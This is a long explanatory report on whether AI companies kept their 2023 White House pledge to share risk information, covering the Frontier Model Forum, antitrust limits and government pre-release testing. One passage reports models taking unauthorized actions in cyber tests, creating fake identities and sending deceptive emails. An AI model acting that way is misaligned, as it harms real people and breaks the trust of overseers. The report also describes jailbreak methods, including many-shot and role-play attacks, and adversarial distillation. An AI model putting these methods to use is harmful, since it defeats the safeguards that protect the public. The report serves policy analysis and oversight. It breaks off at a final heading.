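# How frontier AI companies have kept their 2023 White House promise to share risk information

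## What exactly did the companies promise to share?

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises that 16 technology companies made to US President Joe Biden's administration in 2023 and 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on July 21, 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on September 12, 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments.

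The companies promised to test their models for dangers, work toward sharing information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that hold what a model has learned), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The information-sharing commitment is unusually hard for outsiders to check because much of the information it covers is confidential. It is also easy to misremember as stronger than it is.

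### Why competitors might tell each other anything

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers look for these capabilities by red-teaming. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes this as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around the models. A jailbreak is a method for getting past these safeguards.

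No company can be sure of finding every dangerous capability in its own models. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the researcher Caleb Withers pointed to scientists who had "inverted" an AI tool for discovering medicines and used it to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Withers wrote that there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of such capabilities, and for that reason welcomed the commitments' emphasis on outside testing and shared best practices.

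Suppose a tester at Company A discovers that its model, which normally refuses questions about growing a dangerous virus, will answer them if the user presents the request as a scene from a play. Companies B and C trained their models in much the same way, and the trick works on those too. Company A repairs its own model within a day. Unless it tells B and C, so that they can make the same repair, anyone else who knows the trick can switch to their models. Telling a government could help in other ways, because it may employ specialists who can judge whether the model's answers would work, and it may know who has been trying to obtain the virus.

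Companies also have reasons not to share. Company A would reveal a weakness to its competitors, and a written description of a jailbreak is worth stealing. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS commentators, noted that when anyone can download a model, each user has to patch their own copy, so a careless report can alert attackers to a flaw that remains in unpatched copies. Antitrust law was another worry because it restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors. The White House's endorsement did not exempt the companies from that law, but Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, thought it might ease the concern.

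A government may use such knowledge to restrict access to a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their public release, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Anthropic could not easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access generally. According to news reports, federal officials and a corporate user of the models had found that some of the safeguards could be bypassed. If the reports are right, knowledge of one jailbreak was enough to take a leading company's best models off the market, at least for a time. That makes such knowledge valuable to officials and gives companies another reason to hesitate before volunteering it.

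### The commitment, clause by clause

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's full text of the July 2023 commitments, devotes a heading and four sentences to information sharing. In the heading, companies commit to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. (Emergent capabilities are ones that appear in a model without its developers having aimed for them.) "Work toward" describes effort, so a company that spent two years negotiating the terms of an exchange without exchanging anything could still argue that it had worked toward sharing. The other seven headings don't use this phrase and open with verbs such as "invest", "publicly report" and "develop and deploy".

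In the first sentence, the companies "recognize the importance" of information sharing, common standards and best practices, but do not commit to any action.

The firm duty is in the second sentence, where the companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The example given is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. Sharing a standard for how to run a test is different from sharing risk information, such as what one company's test found. A company could fully meet the firm duty by sitting on committees that write guidance, without disclosing any findings about its own models.

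The promise mentions risk information only in its third sentence, which uses a weaker verb than the earlier ones. The forum "can facilitate" exchanges about advances in frontier models' capabilities and about new risks and threats, such as attempts to get around safeguards. It can also help set up technical working groups. Because the subject is the forum and the verb is "can", the sentence permits these exchanges without obliging the companies to take part. It does show what the drafters hoped would be shared through the forum. The word "attempts" suggests that this includes failed attacks and patterns of suspicious use as well as working jailbreaks.

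In the fourth sentence, companies promise that they "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". "Will" is firmer than "can", but companies could engage without sharing any information, since a meeting about policy might count. The drafters also didn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice each company decides for itself.

### The fact sheet's stronger version

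The White House issued a fact sheet the same day. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, keeps an unofficial copy titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments", as well as with civil society and academia, on managing AI risks. The fact sheet omits the words "work toward", "can" and "as appropriate", so it describes a promise to share information rather than to work toward sharing it.

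In one respect, though, the fact sheet is weaker than the full text. Its examples of what the companies will share are best practices for safety, information on attempts to circumvent safeguards, and technical collaboration, but it omits dangerous capabilities, which appear in the full text's heading. The list begins with "includes", so it need not be complete, but someone who read only the fact sheet might not learn that the companies had also agreed to work toward sharing information about such capabilities.

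Early readers tended to follow the fact sheet's stronger version. Ee and O'Brien wrote that the companies had promised to share safety practices and findings on how malicious users could get around safeguards. The full text is probably the better guide to what the companies accepted, since OpenAI reproduced it on its website in *Moving AI governance forward* and only linked to the fact sheet. Yet the administration chose the fact sheet's words to describe the deal to the public, and the companies knew when they signed that it would announce the deal in some form. It seems fair to hold them to both versions, as long as it is clear which one is being applied.

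The two versions diverged slightly further in September. The second fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), repeated the sentence about sharing word for word. The revised full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), added the condition that the forum can facilitate sharing "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Privacy laws and regulations would have applied anyway, since no voluntary promise could override the law. But companies write their own contracts, and a confidentiality term in an agreement with a large customer could keep an incident on that customer's systems from being shared.

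### Three tests

The two versions, read together, yield three tests of increasing difficulty.

Joining a forum where AI developers work on shared safety standards is the easiest part of the promise to check, since outsiders can usually consult a membership list. It is also the firm duty in the full text. Four of the seven first signatories founded such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, within five days of signing.

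The next standard, from the commitment's heading, is working toward sharing. Evidence of this would be steps that make an exchange of risk information possible, such as an agreement on what members will report, a secure channel, or a working group that compares jailbreaks. In the invented case, Company A passes if it has arranged with B and C how to warn one another, even if none of them has sent a warning yet.

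Company A passes the hardest test only if it actually tells B and C, or a government, about the play trick. This is the fact sheet's standard, and it is the one that matters for safety, because a channel for sharing information doesn't help anyone fix their models unless companies use it.

Wang and colleagues divided the commitment similarly when they scored the 16 companies. They asked whether a company belongs to a forum or mechanism, whether that forum shares information on risks, whether the company shares information with other companies, and whether it shares information with governments. The first question matches the first test, the second is close to the second test, and the last two split the third test by recipient. They also gave no credit for information that a company had published. This report likewise counts only non-public information as sharing under the third test, because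 the sixth promise already covers publication and the information that most needs a private channel is information nobody should publish. The signed text contains no such restriction, however, and a company could fairly object that a published jailbreak reaches its competitors as surely as a private warning does.

The available evidence may not show how well a company has done on these tests. The public may know that a channel exists but have only the company's own statement as evidence that it was used. Even if that statement is true, outsiders may be unable to check what was shared. This is normal for the third test because of confidentiality.

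### What the text leaves open

The White House wrote that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but it set no date for joining a forum and no deadline for reporting a discovery. The text covers three broad subjects without listing what companies must share, so a company could not tell whether a jailbreak that works one time in fifty counts. It mentions the US government but no agency, office or contact point that should receive the information. It also does not specify what companies that receive a warning may do with it, or whether they must keep it secret.

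The promise to share risk information doesn't require companies to tell anyone what they have done to keep it. Wang and colleagues note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish information, and that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies carried out the rest. Companies face no penalty for doing nothing. Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, applauded the commitments in the week they were announced but wanted companies to have ways to prove that they had met them.

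Some of this vagueness is natural in a voluntary document that rivals had to agree on, but other parts of the document are more exact. The sixth commitment requires companies to publish a report for every significant new model within scope, and it specifies what the report should include, such as safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The drafters could have written something comparable for private reports to a government agency. Because they did not, a company can do very little under the second commitment and still not clearly break it.

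### Which models, and for how long

Under the scope clause that opens the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Fist pointed out that the commitments would therefore not apply to any system no more capable than GPT-4. That excluded every model on the market on the day of signing.

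This probably does not limit the information-sharing commitment. Five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, model weights, outside reports of flaws, labeling of AI-generated content and public reporting) expressly refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The information-sharing commitment, which is the second of the eight, does not, and it mentions no particular model. On a plain reading, then, in July 2023 the commitment already covered a jailbreak that worked only on GPT-4. A company might answer that the sentences under the heading refer to "frontier" safety and "frontier" capabilities. That argument is fair for capabilities but weak for jailbreaks, since the heading includes "attempts to circumvent safeguards" without that qualifier.

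In September the White House changed the clause to cover a new model only if it was more powerful overall than its own developer's "current most advanced model". This matters most for companies behind the leaders. Under the July wording, a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could release a much better one without having to red-team it or publish a report on it, as long as the new model fell short of the industry's best. The September wording covers that model because it is more powerful than the company's previous best. Neither text specifies whether the first seven signatories moved to the new version. If the reading above is right, the change makes little practical difference to information sharing.

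Under the other general clause, the companies "intend" to keep the commitments in place until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action", but the text does not specify whose regulations count, or whether a law on one of the eight subjects would end only the promise on that subject, all eight promises or none. The question was remote in 2023, when the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* described US legislators as still gathering information and not close to a national AI law. It has become more immediate now that laws such as California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers.

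The only ending the companies wrote down for their commitments is when regulation on the same issues comes into force. A change of president does not end them. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, after the first 15 companies had signed, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the order as having "built on" their commitments. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed instructions to federal agencies but did not bring any regulation on the same issues into force.

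In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported, citing a watchdog group called The Midas Project, that Anthropic had deleted the Biden-era commitments from its website. *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, an unsigned All Global News item, reported that the deleted material included the pledge to share information on managing AI risks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments. Deleting the pledge from the website did not in itself withdraw it, and Clark's statement suggests that Anthropic had not withdrawn it.

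## What have the companies shared with one another?

The signatories' main channel for warning one another is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded on July 26, 2023. It was set up to create trusted, secure ways of sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others. Its members first signed an agreement to share such information in March 2025, 20 months after the forum was founded. The FMF reports that they have since exchanged jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge how much this has helped.

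### Twenty months without an agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began with work other than sharing information among its members. Its dated *Publications* page lists an explainer on red-teaming and the appointment of an executive director in October 2023, then a first round of research grants in April 2024. Amazon and Meta joined that May, and from then on the FMF included all of the first seven signatories except Inflection.

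The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* on March 28, 2025, about 20 months after the White House promise. The FMF said it had spent the past year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what they would share and to set up legal protections.

In the meantime, it took the more modest step of arranging briefings on lessons from members' published work, including OpenAI's reports on malicious users and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. It also helped notify researchers at the other companies.

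Anthropic said that it had briefed other developers about "many-shot jailbreaking" before publishing the technique in April 2024. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an AI answers dangerous questions, then adds a real dangerous question. With enough examples, the model tends to follow the pattern. The attack also worked on other companies' models. Anthropic's briefing is the kind of warning that Company A owes B and C in the invented case of the play trick. It should count as sharing even though the finding later became public, because competitors could start on repairs before attackers read about it. The briefing also shows that a company could warn its rivals without waiting for a signed agreement.

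### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but rivals who know one another's prices, costs or release dates can stop competing on them without openly agreeing to. A safety warning can contain that kind of information. If Company A tells B and C that its unreleased model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, and that it will hold the model back for three months to fix this, it has also told two rivals how good its next product is and when to expect it. A bare description of the play trick reveals much less, so sharing jailbreaks probably carries less legal risk than sharing findings about dangerous capabilities.

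Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that researchers at AI companies have to ask lawyers before sharing information, because whether an exchange is legal can depend heavily on its details, and that the law is too unclear for the lawyers to let them simply contact their counterparts at other companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, a few months before the FMF's members signed their agreement. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. A Lawfare article likewise argued that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies.

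It is hard to tell how much of the delay antitrust concerns explain. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which also have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and the Just Security article recommends legislation that its writers had helped develop. They acknowledge that some sharing is presumably legal already and that rivalry may also limit cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The FMF's members were able to sign their agreement under existing law. Antitrust concerns seem a good explanation for slow and narrow sharing but not for a complete lack of it.

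Congress has removed this kind of doubt before. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Companies remained uncertain, partly because a policy statement could not protect them from private lawsuits, so in 2015 Congress wrote an exemption into law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would create a similar exemption for AI. Companies could exchange information about listed risks, such as help with biological or cyber weapons, if they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. They would have to prove this if anyone sued, and recipients would need internal controls against other uses. Exchanging price or cost information would remain illegal. The exemption would probably cover a warning that the play trick unlocks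 help with a virus, but it would not cover a warning about a jailbreak that only produces insults.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model's release if they notify the Justice Department first. That is much more controversial than sharing jailbreaks. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But an objection to rivals jointly slowing their products does not apply to one company telling another about a flaw in a filter.

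### What the agreement allows

The FMF agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as the play trick or poisoned training data. The second is threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them. For example, a member might share the network addresses of a group trying to steal model weights. The third is "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm. A member might report that its model had begun to give useful help with a chemical weapon, or could carry out a cyberattack largely unaided.

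These categories match the subjects in the commitment's heading fairly well and are more specific, since the White House text has no examples of attackers or attack methods. But the sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. The FMF has not announced any event that would require a member to report, or any deadline for reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum's May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists nine permitted uses of shared information: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in the recipient's own systems. Most of these uses carry a limit such as "for safety and security purposes only".

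Under "safe development", members may generate artificial training data to close known safety gaps. Company B could write thousands of variations on A's play trick and train its own model to refuse them all, but it could not use A's warning in a sales pitch. These limits on use give A some reason to trust B. They also help with antitrust concerns by keeping the exchange separate from ordinary competition. The FMF has not published how it would detect violations.

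### What members say they have exchanged

The fullest account of the results is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 16, 2026. The FMF reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A repository may be more useful than a single warning because a tester can run all of it against a new model before release and see which jailbreaks still work.

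Members also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. These are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus spreads between cells or how to exploit a flaw in a web server. A model that refused every such request would be useless to many scientists and cybersecurity defenders. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing the models. The FMF intended to publish more about these resources later in 2026.

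If the update is accurate, the Frontier Model Forum's members, as a group, have done the hardest part, which is to actually share information. In May the Forum added that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it named none of these improvements and described the sharing as something members had "piloted".

The FMF has not published the agreement's text, the number of exchanges or the names of contributors, and it has not identified any fix that resulted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each of the six members contributes. Because the White House promise binds each company separately, the FMF's statement about its members collectively does not show whether each one has kept it.

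It is reasonable to keep a working jailbreak secret, but harder to justify withholding totals. The FMF could report without helping attackers that, for example, members had shared details of 40 vulnerabilities in a year and fixed 30. A count for each company would be more sensitive, because a member that honestly reported many flaws might look careless.

In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took public comments on a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it released in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale could help companies decide which jailbreaks deserve a warning, a question the White House text left open. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said the industry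 previously had no agreed method for assessing how serious a bypass was. Members therefore apparently had no common way to rank any cyber jailbreaks they exchanged in the sharing agreement's first year. The FMF did not present the scale as a product of that agreement, so it is better evidence of cooperation on standards than of private warnings.

### Sharing information about copied models

The most specific reported use of the channel concerns model copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation".

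In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when someone covertly uses another company's model as the teacher, often against the owner's terms. They might open thousands of accounts, ask the model to solve mathematics and coding problems, and train on the answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the model's step-by-step reasoning is a main target. Companies usually hide this reasoning from users, and people trying to copy the model write prompts to make it reveal the reasoning.

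Each company sees only the traffic to its own models, so sharing information helps. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and "hashed" prompts, which are scrambled so that companies can match them without revealing the originals. If the same suspicious accounts turn up at two companies, both have better grounds to block them.

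The cooperation had gone less far than Bloomberg's headline suggests. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4, two months after the report, that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it jointly, though each company could still block a copier on its own. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's, whose sources described sharing for detection. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

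The FMF defends this work on safety grounds. Someone who copies a model can reproduce its skills without its safeguards. For example, a copy trained on the original's coding answers may become good at hacking, yet learn little or nothing of the original's training to refuse dangerous requests. The copy also lacks the filters that the owner runs around the original. If the copier then releases it for anyone to download, Meserole argued, malicious users can exploit its abilities without safeguards.

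The argument is sound but limited. It is strongest for copies that gain skills such as hacking or biology, and weakest for those that mainly get better at writing emails. The danger comes from a powerful model without safeguards, however its developer made it. An openly released model built without copying could pose the same risk, since users can cheaply remove its training to refuse.

The companies also have an obvious commercial motive, since copying a model costs much less than building one. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described one kind of distillation by researchers as largely accepted, provided that they aren't trying to build models that compete with the company's own. That condition protects the company's business, whereas one based on safety would depend on which capabilities the researchers copied and what safeguards they added.

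Distillation also fits the White House promise only loosely. Someone who copies a model by asking it harmless algebra questions hasn't made it do anything its safeguards forbid, although tricking it into revealing hidden reasoning comes closer. Distillation is also the easiest thing for rivals to share information about, because reporting a copier helps protect every leading company's investment, including the reporting company's own. A company that reports a jailbreak admits a weakness and helps its competitors. Cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that companies would tell one another about an embarrassing failure.

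### Tests of each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further on their own in 2025. Each ran its safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models so that the other's testers could see how the models themselves behaved. This gave the testers access that ordinary customers lacked. A rival's testers may also look for problems that a developer's own staff have missed.

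Both companies published their findings, so outsiders can check far more of this exchange than of anything the FMF has reported. But the exchange covered models already on the market, so it could not prevent a flawed release. It was also a single round of tests between two companies, which does not give the rest of the industry a way to pass on urgent warnings.

### Who is outside the channel

Ten of the 16 signatories do not belong to the FMF: Inflection, all eight companies that signed in September 2023, and Apple. A warning about a jailbreak would be more useful to Cohere and Stability AI, which develop their own models, than to Palantir, which mostly builds products around other companies' models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, never made the White House commitments and is not a member either. It competes directly with the six members, and a jailbreak that they have all fixed may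 still work on its Grok models.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. Its list of publications, which runs to July 31, announces no pilot or new member. Just Security noted in August that SpaceXAI and smaller companies remained outside. There is no public sign that a pilot has begun, though one could have started privately.

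The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a second body, a safety standards organization without government oversight, by early 2027. They are modeling it on FINRA, the industry body that regulates US stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

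## What have the companies shared with governments?

Several leading developers now let US government staff test at least some of their models before release. The fact sheet's version of the promise calls for companies to tell officials about dangers they discover themselves, but cases of this are much harder to find.

In the invented case, Company A could send an engineer to a government committee that writes guidance on testing. The guidance might mention role-play jailbreaks in general, but officials would learn nothing about A's model. A could also give government testers pre-deployment access, which would let them test the model before its public release. They might find the play trick in a few weeks of work or they might miss it, but if A told them about the trick, they would know what A knows.

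### The reporting duty of 2023

For about a year, the US government could require disclosure. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over private industry for national defense. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to demand reports from any company that was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This initial threshold was about five times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their red-teaming, including any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons.

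The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring companies to submit these reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

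These reports were disclosure in the full sense, since companies had to give the government their own findings. But officials did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell how much the government learned. The reports are also poor evidence that the companies kept a voluntary promise, because reporting was mandatory.

The AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024, was a much looser arrangement. It brought together more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to help write guidance on subjects such as red-teaming. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all joined. Their membership satisfies the White House text's firm duty to join a forum that develops shared standards, but it does not show that any company told the government about a particular jailbreak or capability.

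### Letting officials test the models

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The agreements let the institute test their major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published results for both. Using publicly known jailbreaks, the American testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases.

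Under agreements like these, the useful information often goes from the government to the company. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff then found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

Government testers can also find behavior they weren't looking for, which a company may not have seen and so could not report. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code,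 and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release for cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) described these agreements as broader and more structured than the Biden-era arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

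The Washington Examiner's list of companies with testing arrangements doesn't include Meta or Amazon. Around the same time, Amazon Web Services agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon for use in classified systems, but that agreement doesn't give safety testers early access to a model. In June, Meserole told Congress that "many" frontier developers had voluntary channels with the US government, which leaves open whether all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) did.

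Giving government testers access to a model has the advantage that it doesn't rely on the company to be candid. The disadvantage is that testers have less time with the model than the developer's staff, who may have worked with it for months beforehand. The company could also hand over the model without mentioning a problem its staff had already found. Public descriptions of the CAISI agreements focus on access and don't make clear whether companies must also share the results of their own tests.

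CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Five weeks after the May agreements, another part of the department issued the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the government's AI reviews, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the suspension took effect within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30. So when a company shares risk information with CAISI, it is sharing it with the department that can suspend access to its models.

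### The executive order of June 2026

Ten days before that suspension, Trump signed an executive order that offered developers a more formal way to submit models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework would let developers ask whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

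An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. News reports tend to describe them as the 30 days before public release.

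The order provides for access but does not ask developers to report dangers they have found. However, a company asking whether its model is covered would presumably have to describe what the model can do. The threshold is also based on hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help design a biological virus might not be covered.

The order's cybersecurity clearinghouse comes closer to an exchange of information. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and help distribute the fixes. If Company A's model finds a flaw in a hospital's records software, the company could report it there.

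That would be valuable, but the flaw would be in someone else's product. The 2023 promise concerns dangers in the companies' own models and attempts to get around their safeguards. The order's description of the clearinghouse doesn't provide for reports of the play trick. The White House also didn't name any participating company, according to Protect Democracy, so outsiders can't check who has reported even ordinary software flaws.

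GOLD EAGLE also appears to depend on the legal protection that Congress gave to sharing cybersecurity information in 2015. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. When Protect Democracy sued on September 1, 2026, the protection was due to expire again at the end of the month. A senior official had conceded at GOLD EAGLE's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

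### A framework that the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An unnamed official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended a White House briefing on August 4. Attendees told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, which excludes models that anyone can download. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but they said the framework does not clearly define these two criteria. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of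 who used it and limits on employee access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that were nearly ready for release.

A review that late can inform a decision about release, but it leaves little time to retrain a model. It may also miss dangers that arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally.

Nolan reported that some companies had agreed to the arrangement. The government was already doing a good deal of review by then. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The framework seems to have formalized access that at least some companies were already providing.

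Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued when it received nothing. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

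According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government said in its refusal letter that the framework is seven pages long and that 28 of the other records are messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it compiled the lists of partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director, a White House office. This is some of the firmest evidence that private information reached the government, but it concerned who would use the models rather than what could go wrong with them.

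The government's main reason for withholding the framework is that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites the 2015 cybersecurity law, the confidentiality of internal deliberations and, for the partner lists, confidential business information. The national security exemption applies only to classified records, so it is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, unless the government has since classified the document. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

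Critics object for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that rules for such an important technology can't be both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute sees a licensing system taking shape in secret. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can question it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

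Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI rules, organized a joint letter to Trump on September 9. Its signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might need to keep parts of the White House AI framework secret, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The letter also warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

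The coalition's distinction seems right. Publishing the exact hacking tests could help a developer train a model to do badly on them, and publishing the results could help attackers. There seems to be much less reason to keep secret whether a participating company has to disclose its own test results, or which office it should call. The secrecy also makes it harder to judge sharing beyond the United States, which matters because the 2023 promise was to work toward sharing with "governments", in the plural. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

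### The White House Accord

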